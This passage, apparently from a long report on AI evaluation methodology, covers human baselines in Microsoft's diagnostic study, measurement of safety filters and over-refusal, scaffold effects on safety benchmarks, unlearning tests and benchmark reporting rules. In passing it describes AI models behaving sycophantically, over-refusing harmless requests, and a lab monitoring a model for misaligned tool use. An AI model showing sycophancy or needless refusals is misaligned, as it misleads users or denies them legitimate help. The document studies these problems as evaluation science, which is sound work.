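The audit measures how old the evidence is, and old evidence can still be correct. Newer models will probably succeed at any task an older model could do, but they may well also succeed at tasks it failed. For example, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) describes a study of emergency room diagnoses that used o1-preview, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The model did better than the physicians, and its age gives no reason to doubt that result.

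Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions tend to use weaker models and found no clear difference. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in those papers, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger.

The best available model is also the wrong standard for some questions. A hospital that can afford only a cheap model needs to know how that model performs. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis with only affordable models but lacked historical prices. Their audit is more convincing as a criticism of abstracts than of experiments, because a test of GPT-4o mini can be useful in 2026 if the abstract names the model. Their proposed checklist, VERSIO-AI, would require the exact version.

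### Which people count as the human baseline

Researchers who compare a model with people have to decide which people. *Position: Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews such comparisons. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei also co-wrote, summarizes its main criticisms. Many human baselines come from small samples or from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students. People and models sometimes answer different questions, which may explain a difference in their scores. Many papers also report the human score without an estimate of its uncertainty, although an average from ten people can easily be several points off.

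Romero and colleagues propose using the whole world's population as the reference. They define a task's difficulty as −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the share of people who would succeed and *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a task that one person in 100 could do has a difficulty of 2. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so they use a language model to estimate *p* from the results of people who took tests such as PISA, the international school assessment. This replaces a biased sample with a model's estimates for people who never took the test. The researchers could check such estimates only by predicting a larger group's results from those of a subgroup.

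A more modest remedy is to describe the people fully. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, calls for reporting how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. In Microsoft's comparison of an AI system with physicians, the resources the physicians could use changed the result considerably.

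### Twenty-one physicians without textbooks

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) could diagnose difficult cases with a success rate "more than four times higher" than that of a group of experienced physicians (King and Nori, 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*).

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the experiment. They turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a test that proceeds as follows:

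1. The physician or AI system reads a summary of two or three sentences.
2. It asks questions about the patient or orders tests. A language model with access to the full case answers, and invents a plausible result if the original article has none.
3. It commits to a diagnosis. Another language model grades this from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which one language model plays five doctors. For example, one doctor lists likely diseases and another looks for evidence against the most likely one.

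The human baseline was 21 physicians from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. They averaged 11.8 minutes per case and got 19.9% of cases right. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO got 85.5% right.

The two scores come from different sets of cases, one of the faults that Wei and colleagues criticize. The AI system's score covers all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only the newest 56. The AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so the mismatch did not create the gap. Tuning and memorization are also unlikely explanations, because the developers did not use the 56 cases when building the system, and most of the cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

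The grader could have been biased too, because it used OpenAI's o3, the same model that played the five doctors. Microsoft's physicians checked 112 of its grades and disagreed with five of them, four because the grader had been too strict.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object in *AI vs doctors* that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions, but chance cannot explain a gap of over 65 points. Even if individual physicians' scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average would be only about 2.2 points (10/√21). Having only 56 cases adds several more points of uncertainty, but that is still far less than the gap, and the best physician scored 41%. A larger group of generalists would have given a more precise answer to the same question.

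The more serious objection, which Carvalho and colleagues also raise, is that the physicians worked alone and from memory. Microsoft banned searching because the original cases are online and a physician might have found the answer, just as coding agents found published fixes for the bugs in SWE-bench Pro. The ban makes sense in a test of what physicians know, but it produces a weak baseline for a claim about how well they diagnose patients, because in practice they look things up and ask colleagues.

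Doctors also refer difficult patients to specialists. The journal selects its cases for difficulty, and Nori and colleagues write that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master all of them. They leave open whether AI should be compared with a single doctor or a hospital team.

### What the five virtual doctors add

The baseline for the MAI-DxO scaffold is o3 alone, which scored 78.6% with a minimal prompt. The standard version of MAI-DxO scored 81.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the lead over the physicians therefore came from o3.

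The scaffold did reduce the estimated cost of medical tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. A version that spent $2,396 per case, less than the physicians' $2,963, still got 79.9% of cases right, so the system's advantage doesn't depend on ordering more tests.

The version that scored 85.5% runs several panels of virtual doctors and has another panel choose the final diagnosis. Its lead over o3 was significant, but o3 ran only once per case. A fairer baseline would have run o3 several times per case and added a final step to choose among the answers. The scaffold helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

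### Physicians with textbooks and web search

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a new version of the study, which *Science* published on October 22. This time, physicians could use references in some of the comparisons. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) gives the scores with and without references in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

| Study | What physicians could use | Physicians, % | MAI-DxO, % | Difference, points |
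|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint | No outside sources | 19.9 | 85.5 | 65.6 |
| 2026, *Science* | No reference materials | 22 | 83 | 61 |
| 2026, *Science* | Textbooks and web search | 36 | 83 | 47 |

The difference shrank by 18.6 points between the preprint and the last row, and the reference materials account for 14 of those points if the groups of physicians were otherwise similar. If any physicians found the original article through web search, 36% would be too high an estimate of their ability, and the AI system would still be well ahead.

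The choice of comparison group also affects the headline. 박's subheading calls the system up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors, a figure based on physicians who had no references. In *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, Revell (2026) writes "more than twice as accurate", which matches the comparison with physicians who had references. Both figures come from the same study, but the second comparison is closer to how doctors work.

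The kind of case matters about as much as the references. On a separate set of emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. *SDBench*, the benchmark's web page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a data set from anonymized hospital records, which is probably where these cases come from. They should be more typical of hospital work than cases that a journal selected for their difficulty. The preprint included no patients who were healthy or had harmless complaints, so it couldn't measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there.

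Giving the physicians reference materials addresses only part of the criticism. 박 cites TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were again internists or generalists, whereas hospitals would give such cases to specialists or teams. The results support the claim that MAI-DxO diagnoses written cases much better than a generalist working alone, even one with a library. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called them an important step toward "medical superintelligence". Supporting his claim would require a comparison with specialists and teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

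The study also has the kind of gap that Gringras and Salahshoor measured. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), the researchers tested models without the scaffold, including o3 and GPT-5, which was already 14 months old when the paper appeared. Using a newer model would probably increase the AI system's lead, while comparing the system with specialists would probably reduce it.

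## Claims that a safety measure works

The apparent benefit of a safety mitigation depends on what it is compared with, as does the lead of Microsoft's AI system over physicians. Whether the benefit is worth having also depends on the mitigation's drawbacks.

Suppose a company adds a filter to its chat assistant, which then refuses 95 of 100 harmful test requests but also 0.5% of harmless ones. If users send one million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day, the assistant wrongly refuses 5,000 harmless requests, and about 98% of all refusals are mistakes (5,000 of 5,095). Those mistakes may be acceptable if the filter blocks requests about nerve gas but not if it blocks rude jokes, so the 95% figure alone isn't enough to judge the filter.

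The 95% should also be compared with the results of using no filter and of using a simpler one. If the assistant already refused 80 of the 100 harmful requests without the filter, the filter adds only 15. If a simple list of banned words would have stopped 90 of them with 1,000 wrong refusals, the filter stops 5 more harmful requests but adds 4,000 wrong refusals, or 800 for each extra harmful request stopped. With only 100 test requests, a difference of 5 could easily be due to chance.

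### The systems checklist applied to a filter

Most of the questions to ask about the filter correspond to errors on the checklist that van der Kouwe and colleagues used for security papers. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Question | Error | How the company's claim could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company test the protection it claims? | E1 | It claims protection in every language but tests only English |
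| Did it count wrong refusals and missed harmful requests? | E3 | It publishes only the 95% |
| Did it test the abilities most likely to suffer? | A1 | The filter blocks chemistry questions, but the company tests history |
| Did it measure computing cost and delay? | E2 | Every answer takes a second longer |
| Did it test each component alone? | E4 | A new prompt, added at the same time, does most of the work |
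| Did it keep tuning and test data apart? | C3 | It adjusted the filter until it caught 95 of the same 100 requests |
| Is the baseline the unprotected assistant? | D1 | The "unprotected" version already has the prompt that causes most wrong refusals |
| Did the simplest alternative get a fair trial? | D3 | The word list is ten years old |

D1, using a bad baseline, is easy to confuse with E4, in which the company tests the components only in combination. D1 makes the published numbers wrong. With E4, the numbers may be right, but a reader can't tell which component produced the benefit.

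Attackers also adapt, so defenses that their developers tested only against fixed, weak attacks have often failed stronger tests.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

A company could also choose the wrong baseline by comparing its new model, which has the safety measure, with an older one. The new model may score higher on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined how often this could happen.

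They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into a single capability score. This score is the weighted sum that best separates the models. They then calculated how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

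The correlation with general ability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, which relies on people's votes. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, so these two "alignment" benchmarks followed general ability about as closely as another capability test would. The figures are rough because, with only 26 models, a correlation of 62% has a 95% interval of about 30% to 80%.

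Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability improvement as a safety improvement. They point out that computer systems researchers have less of this problem, because speed and security are easier to tell apart. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are weak examples of safety tests, since both mainly measure how much people like an answer. Even when safety scores correlate highly with capability, the more capable models may be safer because they make fewer harmful mistakes. But a higher score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a particular mitigation works unless the comparison is with the same model without it.

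### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate AI models that read conversations with Claude and block those that seem to involve, for example, making chemical weapons. Anthropic's 2025 announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, compares protection, over-refusal and computing cost with and without the classifiers. The first version raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

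The 2025 announcement adds that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the rise was zero. An increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean 3,800 more refusals per million requests. To show that a change is negligible, developers have to decide in advance how large a change would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit, which is called an equivalence test.

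The second version has two stages. The first is a probe, a very small classifier that reads Claude's internal calculations. It screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also reports how much computation the designs tried during development required.

| System | Computing cost, % of the first version's | Requests refused in real use, % |
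|---|---|---|
| First version, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 0.073 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage screening without the probe | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Final system with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The 40-fold saving that the paper emphasizes is relative to the single classifier, the most expensive design in the table. The saving relative to the first version is about 29-fold (100/3.5), which is still large. It fits Anthropic's estimate that the final system adds about 1% to computing costs, since the first version added 23.7% and 3.5% of that is 0.8%. That estimate is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model.

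Only part of the saving in compute comes from the new design. Two-stage screening without the probe reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single classifier, but an updated classifier and more efficient software accounted for a factor of 3, leaving a factor of about 1.8 for the second stage. Van der Kouwe and colleagues ask for components to be tested separately because a system may beat its rivals merely through a faster implementation.

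The refusal figures depend even more on the baseline. Anthropic's summary has an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the paper's comparison, the rebuilt first version refused 0.073% of requests, so the drop is 32%, and two intermediate designs refused less than the final system. Different thresholds may explain much of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073%. A classifier scores each conversation and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces over-refusal but lets more harmful answers through, so a refusal rate means little without the protection measured at the same threshold.

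Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless requests, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all requests that were refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the over-refusal rate is at most 0.05%, or 500 wrong refusals per million requests.

Other safeguards may be harder to run with little computing power. OpenAI checks all tool use by its Astra model for signs of misaligned behavior and describes the computing power required as significant, according to *Exstill* (2026).

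### Over-refusal depends on who is asking

A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for a small group of users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of the much harder ones in GPQA. If one request in 1,000 were a chemistry question of that difficulty, refusing 26% of them would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate, but a chemist would still find the assistant nearly useless for some work. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones weren't capable enough at chemistry.

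*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studies another such group, students who defended computer networks against professional attackers in a competition. It uses 2,390 of their requests to AI models, all of which had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal counts as a mistake.

Refusals of harmful and harmless items should also be considered together. In *BioFirewall* (2026), models screened biological sequences, some of which belonged to toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Opus was much better at telling the two kinds apart, but Sonnet would look better if only the toxins were counted.

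The paper also shows that the share of toxins detected differs by an order of magnitude depending on whether a refusal to process a sequence counts as a detected hazard or as a missing answer. Both choices are defensible, because a refusal stops the request but doesn't show that the model recognized the toxin.

### Six models in three scaffolds

A comparison with the unprotected model is fair only if nothing else changes. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how far a safety score can move when nobody has added or removed a mitigation and only the scaffold, the question format or the scoring method is different. The study used four benchmarks:

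- BBQ has 800 questions about short passages and tests for social bias. Half of the passages don't contain the answer, and the right choice is then "unknown".
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench, combined into one benchmark, supply 125 harmful requests that a model should refuse and 375 harmless ones that it should answer.
- A sycophancy test has 500 questions in which the user expresses an opinion, and the model should not simply agree.

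The sycophancy questions replaced a set that Gringras had registered in advance. Gringras later realized that the original set tested factual knowledge about AI, not sycophancy, and kept it as a control.

Six models from six companies answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model can reason in steps and use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first copy may revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the task into smaller questions, answers each separately and combines the answers. This produced 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. Most of the excluded answers came from the wrong version of Google's Gemini.

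The share of answers scored as safe was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras decided in advance to treat differences of up to 2 percentage points as negligible, and ReAct and the critic passed an equivalence test at that margin. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 answers.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

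Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually didn't pass the options to the steps that answered the smaller questions. Suppose a passage mentions two people who missed a train, and the question is who forgot the tickets, with "unknown" as one of the options. The model might turn this into "Which of the two is more likely to have forgotten the tickets?" and answer it without being given "unknown" as an option. The last step receives the original question and its options, but it also receives that misleading answer.

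Gringras recorded the input to each step and found markers of answer options in 75 of 150 original questions but in only 8 of the 423 smaller ones. To find out how much this mattered, Gringras restored the options for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA and added an instruction to consider them.

| Model | Safe answers of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
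| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Together, the five models lost 173 safe answers and recovered 103 of them, about 60%. The added instruction may have contributed, so this isn't a precise measure of the missing options' effect. Longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the loss. On a similar set of 200 questions, asking models to reason at length with the options in view changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points.

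Much of the 7.3-point drop is therefore probably a measurement artifact when taken as evidence about the models' values. The drop is real for anyone who gives multiple-choice questions to this scaffold, but most users don't ask questions in that form.

### Multiple choice or free answers

Because options were missing, Gringras tested the effect of question format separately. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words.

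| Benchmark | Multiple choice, % | Free answer, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Apart from the control, changing the format changed the scores by about 5 to 20 points. If a developer tested a model for sycophancy with multiple-choice questions before adding a mitigation and with free answers afterwards, they could report a gain of almost 20 points even if the mitigation did nothing. Format can also change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy most often in multiple choice (57.1%, compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.6), but Opus 4.6 led with free answers (75.0%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

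These differences come from the whole test procedure, not just the format. A program compared the multiple-choice answers with a key, while an AI judge graded the free answers. If the judge was lenient, part of the gain comes from the grading. The control was meant to help detect this, but it had only ten questions, and its 95% interval runs from −16 to +15 points.

The format results also don't explain the loss under map-reduce. Models did better on TruthfulQA when they answered freely, but map-reduce, which hides the answer options during the intermediate steps, lowered their score by 19.3 points. The two experiments change different things, because under map-reduce the model still has to choose an option at the end.

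### Searching for refusals by keyword

A quick way to count refusals is to search the answers for phrases such as "I can't help with that". An earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding* did this for XSTest and OR-Bench. The current version uses Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, as Gringras had planned, and compares the two methods on five exploratory findings. Keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of them.

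Map-reduce reduced over-refusal under both scoring methods, by 15.3 points with keywords and 13.7 with the judge. But the 14.2-point "boundary softening" in DeepSeek under keyword scoring was a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction with the judge, and the rate of "information leakage" within the scaffold was 39.3% with keywords but 4.4% with the judge. Long answers are a particular problem for keyword scoring because an agent may write at length about a request before it refuses or complies, and the scorer tended to misclassify this reasoning as partial compliance.

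The judge is more credible than the keyword scorer, but it can still be wrong. Gringras measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.35 between the keyword scorer and the judge, and 0.86 between the judge and Claude Opus 4.6. But a check with GPT-5.2 on a small sample of XSTest and OR-Bench answers gave only 0.49. People would have to grade a sample to settle which model is right.

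*Defensive Refusal Bias* also uses text patterns to find refusals. It checks the results against human judgments, which is a sensible precaution with this method.

A score that combines harmless and harmful requests can mislead even with a perfect judge. Because 375 of the 500 requests in XSTest and OR-Bench are harmless, a model that answered everything, including all the harmful requests, would score 75%. The six models averaged 74.5% with direct questions. Map-reduce raised this average by 8.4 points, which could be mistaken for an improvement in safety. GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), but Llama 4 refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%), a drop that is visible only when the two kinds of request are scored separately.

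### A critic that made models too cautious

The scaffold with a critic comes closest to a safety mitigation, since the critic looks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false answers. With this scaffold, the TruthfulQA score rose from 83.5% to 87.6%, and models chose "unknown" more often when a BBQ passage didn't contain the answer (98.6%, up from 96.8%).

However, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage did contain the answer. A developer who tested only passages without an answer would report less bias and miss this loss of ability, which is about nine times as large as the gain. The loss is also hard to see in the average over all four benchmarks, which fell by only 0.8 points.

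Gringras then tested whether the instructions or the extra steps caused this kind of loss. Models answered 300 BBQ questions in several four-step scaffolds, whose instructions to look for bias ranged from mild to strong. The mildest instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points. The strongest lowered it in all six models, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). The instructions therefore matter much more than the number of steps. E4 calls for this kind of separate test, although Gringras presents the results as descriptive because the analysis did not follow the registered plan.

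Training a model to be safe can reduce its abilities. Gringras cites Huang and colleagues, who found that such training lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by 7 to 31%, a loss they call a "safety tax".

### Two models that moved in opposite directions

The map-reduce scaffold greatly changed how often some models resisted sycophancy, but it seemed to have no effect because the average score rose by only 0.4 points. Opus 4.6's rate of resisting sycophancy fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. With about 500 questions per model, changes this large are very unlikely to be chance.

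The smaller questions may explain part of the difference. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in its smaller questions for 50.4% of the items, compared with 25.8% for Llama. Answers were more sycophantic when a model did this. But nobody varied the mentions experimentally, and with only five models in this part of the study, many other differences between them could produce the same pattern.

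The average would not help a company that used Opus in this scaffold. Gringras therefore recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold, and advises against deciding whether to release a model based on one combined safety score. The estimated reliability of such a score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so its reliability is very uncertain.

### One tested model helped build the test

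Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. Many small decisions, such as how to word a prompt or extract an answer, could have favored Opus without anyone noticing. An earlier Claude model had also written the sycophancy questions.

All models ran through the same code, and Gringras repeated the main analysis without Opus. The loss under map-reduce shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained clear, while the small effects of ReAct and the critic were no longer statistically significant. Opus also had the largest overall loss under map-reduce, which is hard to reconcile with a general advantage for Opus. The finding that map-reduce lowers scores is fairly safe, but Opus's ranking is less certain until someone repeats the study with software built by other means, as Gringras recommends.

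### Has the model forgotten?

Some mitigations use unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a trained model. Ideally, researchers would compare the result with a model trained from scratch without that material. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), this is far too expensive for modern language models, so researchers rely on indirect tests. In a test of a security defense, the original software is a full baseline. The original model is only a partial one, because comparing against it shows what the method changed but not how a model that had never learned the material would behave.

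Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that a model can learn from a test what it is supposed to have forgotten. They used questions about invented authors and a small model released before anyone had written the questions. Training the model on questions about some of the authors improved its answers about others, although it could not have known anything about them. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model improves in such a test, it may have kept the knowledge or gained it from the test.

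The answer format can also change whether an unlearning method appears to work. In a test meant to recover biology knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned, the model scored 53.9% when it picked a letter and 26.3% when it wrote the answer. Two unlearning methods seemed to reduce knowledge slightly when models picked letters, but one of them seemed to increase it when models wrote their answers. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) likewise finds that two ways of evaluating the same unlearning methods give conflicting results, most clearly for Qwen3-32B.

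Unlearning can also remove too much. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) warns that a model may still do well on broad benchmarks after losing harmless knowledge close to the target. If a general test of 1,000 questions has 20 on ordinary virology, a model that forgets the whole field loses at most 2 percentage points. Developers need a separate test of neighboring subjects to detect this, just as they need to test a filter on harmless chemistry.

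Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information a test could add, and report results in several answer formats. They also suggest checking whether the model can still reproduce the unwanted text from a short prompt. If it can, unlearning has failed, but a model that can't may still know the facts without having memorized that particular text. Their experiments show that the usual tests can either overstate or understate how well unlearning worked, but they cover only a few unlearning methods and academic benchmarks, so they don't show how often these errors occur.

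## Reporting rules and the errors they would catch

Gringras noticed the missing answer options in a record of what each step of the scaffold had received, not in the scores. Reporting rules are meant to give outsiders this kind of evidence. Computer companies have worked under such rules since the late 1980s, and AI researchers have begun to write their own.

### SPEC's full disclosure

Under SPEC's run rules, anyone who publishes a score from the 2026 suites must disclose enough for someone else to reproduce it, including the hardware, the software versions, every non-default setting and the file that controlled the run. A SPEC program called sysinfo examines the machine automatically, which makes it harder to forget something.

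Testers can't always know in advance which details matter. SPEC's rules include an invented example in which installing an operating system's manual pages also installs two dozen other programs, each of which uses 2% of a processor. A tester who discovers this leaves the manual pages out, discloses the choice and asks SPEC to add a note to earlier results. If AI leaderboards had a similar rule, they would have had to add notes to old Terminal-Bench scores once Anthropic showed how strongly memory limits affect them.

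An official SPEC score has to cover a complete suite. Researchers who can't follow the rules may still publish, but they have to disclose the deviations and put "est." or "estimated" next to each number. ServeTheHome, for example, labels its SPEC CPU 2026 scores as unofficial estimates.

SPEC's separate base and peak scores came out of a debate about tuning. According to Weicker, testers at first listed their compiler settings in a few short lines, but later used up to three lines for a single program. Some settings made the compiler assume things that held for one benchmark program but would have made other programs fail. In January 1994 SPEC therefore introduced the "base" score, which requires the same settings for every program in a suite. Testers can add a "peak" score with separate settings for each program, but SPEC won't publish a peak score on its website without the base score.

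Weicker adds that most companies advertise the higher peak number, so some customers may not know that base scores exist. An AI developer could likewise publish one score from a standard scaffold and token budget and another from its best setup, but it would probably put the second in the headline.

SPEC has no independent auditor and assumes that testers are honest. A committee reviews results before they appear on SPEC's website, but companies can publish elsewhere without review. If they do, any SPEC member can request the raw result file. The tester must supply it within 10 working days, and it then becomes public. In SPEC's example, a company claims a score of 1,000, and a competitor learns from the file that the company used 50 chips. The competitor can then advertise its own score of 999 with 25 chips.

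The Transaction Processing Performance Council, which runs database benchmarks, uses certified auditors. Weicker explains that they check both the speed measurements and whether the database protects its data, for example by keeping completed changes after a system failure. A database without such protection could be faster, but businesses wouldn't trust it.

Reviewing results can also reveal faults in the benchmark itself. In 2001, observations during reviews led SPEC to discover that its file server benchmark no longer worked as designed on fast processors. SPEC suspended sales of the benchmark and released a corrected version, and companies had to submit new results.

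### MLPerf's review by competitors

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. According to Intel's *What is MLPerf?*, the closed division keeps the AI model and software comparable so that differences in results come from the hardware, while the open division allows innovation. A company that uses a faster method with a different model can therefore still take part, but its result appears in a separate table.

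The rules for the 2024 rounds of MLPerf describe the review:

1. All companies submit their code and result logs by the same deadline. Only the participants and the review committee can see them.
2. Each company reviews at least one other company's entry. It has a week to file objections, which must cite the lines of code and the rule they break.
3. The committee, which includes a representative of every participant, tries to reach agreement. If it can't, each company has one vote, even on objections to its own entry.
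4. The company corrects the fault. If the committee rejects the correction, it can move the entry to the open division or have it withdrawn.
5. MLCommons, the organization behind MLPerf, publishes all the results at once.

MLPerf describes this as a "balance of interests". Competitors make good reviewers because they know the technology and have a reason to look for faults. But they might also share an interest in overlooking a practice they all use, and outsiders can't check because the deliberations are confidential. The system also depends on having enough competitors. Kanter (2026) announced in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* that the April round had a record 24 organizations.

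In the training benchmarks, companies can also borrow each other's settings during the review if they declare it. This addresses one cause of weak baselines. If the papers on mixed-policy training had gone through such a review, someone defending the SFT baseline could have replaced SRFT's low learning rate with the one used for LUFFY.

The rules also cover advertising. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results to state differences in division, version and verified status in the main text, table or figure. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* shows why readers need these details. AMD cited post-deadline results that reached 108% of the performance of one of Nvidia's chips, but MLCommons had not verified them. AMD's entry for a video model was in the open division, so it wasn't directly comparable with closed-division results.

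### Rules for research papers

Researchers have no equivalent of SPEC's committee, but many computer science conferences now offer artifact evaluation. After a conference accepts a paper, the authors can submit their code and data to a committee of volunteers, often doctoral students, who try to run them. The paper can earn badges for available material, working software and results that the committee reproduced. Participation is usually voluntary.

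Artifact evaluation can find missing files, undocumented software versions and numbers that the code doesn't produce. It is less likely to find a weak baseline, because the volunteer evaluators normally run the authors' scripts. If they had rerun the SFT baseline with the DeepSpeed bug, they would have got about 48% again and confirmed the result.

*Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems* (Hoefler and Belli, 2015) offers twelve rules for judging a comparison. Under these rules, researchers who report a speedup should state whether the baseline is the best single-processor program or their own parallel program running as a single process, and give the baseline's absolute speed. The speedup rule is close to the objection behind COST. Researchers who run only part of a benchmark suite should explain why.

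In two rules on averages, Hoefler and Belli recommend the arithmetic mean for amounts such as time and the harmonic mean for rates. They advise against averaging ratios unless the original measurements are unavailable, and recommend the geometric mean only in that case. Their position is closer to Smith's than to Fleming and Wallace's, so a paper could follow these rules and still have error B5 on van der Kouwe and colleagues' checklist.

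Four more rules cover random variation. Authors should give confidence intervals, check before assuming that measurements are normally distributed, use sound statistical comparisons and consider whether an average is the right summary. For an emergency system, the longest delay may matter more than the mean. Under the remaining rules, authors should document the setup and timing method, show the best performance theoretically possible, and connect points on a graph only where the values between them are meaningful. Showing the theoretical limit would have exposed the 114-fold claim for graphics chips.

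Nobody enforces the twelve rules. A reviewer can cite them when asking for changes, but authors can ignore them if the reviewer doesn't.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, with 13 items based on the settings they looked for in their audit, such as the exact model, the reasoning mode, the tools and the scaffold. Medical researchers already have reporting standards for clinical trials and prediction models that involve AI. One of them, TRIPOD-LLM, has 19 main items and 50 subitems. VERSIO-AI is for the more common studies that test an existing model on a practical task. The checklist is still a candidate, and they opened it for 60 days of public comment. They want journal editors and reviewers to enforce it, and funders to make grants conditional on disclosure and help researchers pay for access to models.

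Describing the setup doesn't explain what a score means. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that every benchmark score rests on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. The usual theory treats a score as ability plus random error, which justifies averaging all the answers. Under item response theory, which Epoch AI uses for its capability index, two models with the same number of right answers can get different ability estimates, because some questions distinguish strong models from weak ones better than others.

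Both theories assume that errors are random, but AI models also respond systematically to details such as wording. Jo and Wilson add this to the usual formula. In a simplified form, the score on question *i* is

*φᵢ* = *θᵢ* + *s*(*xᵢ*) + *εᵢ*,

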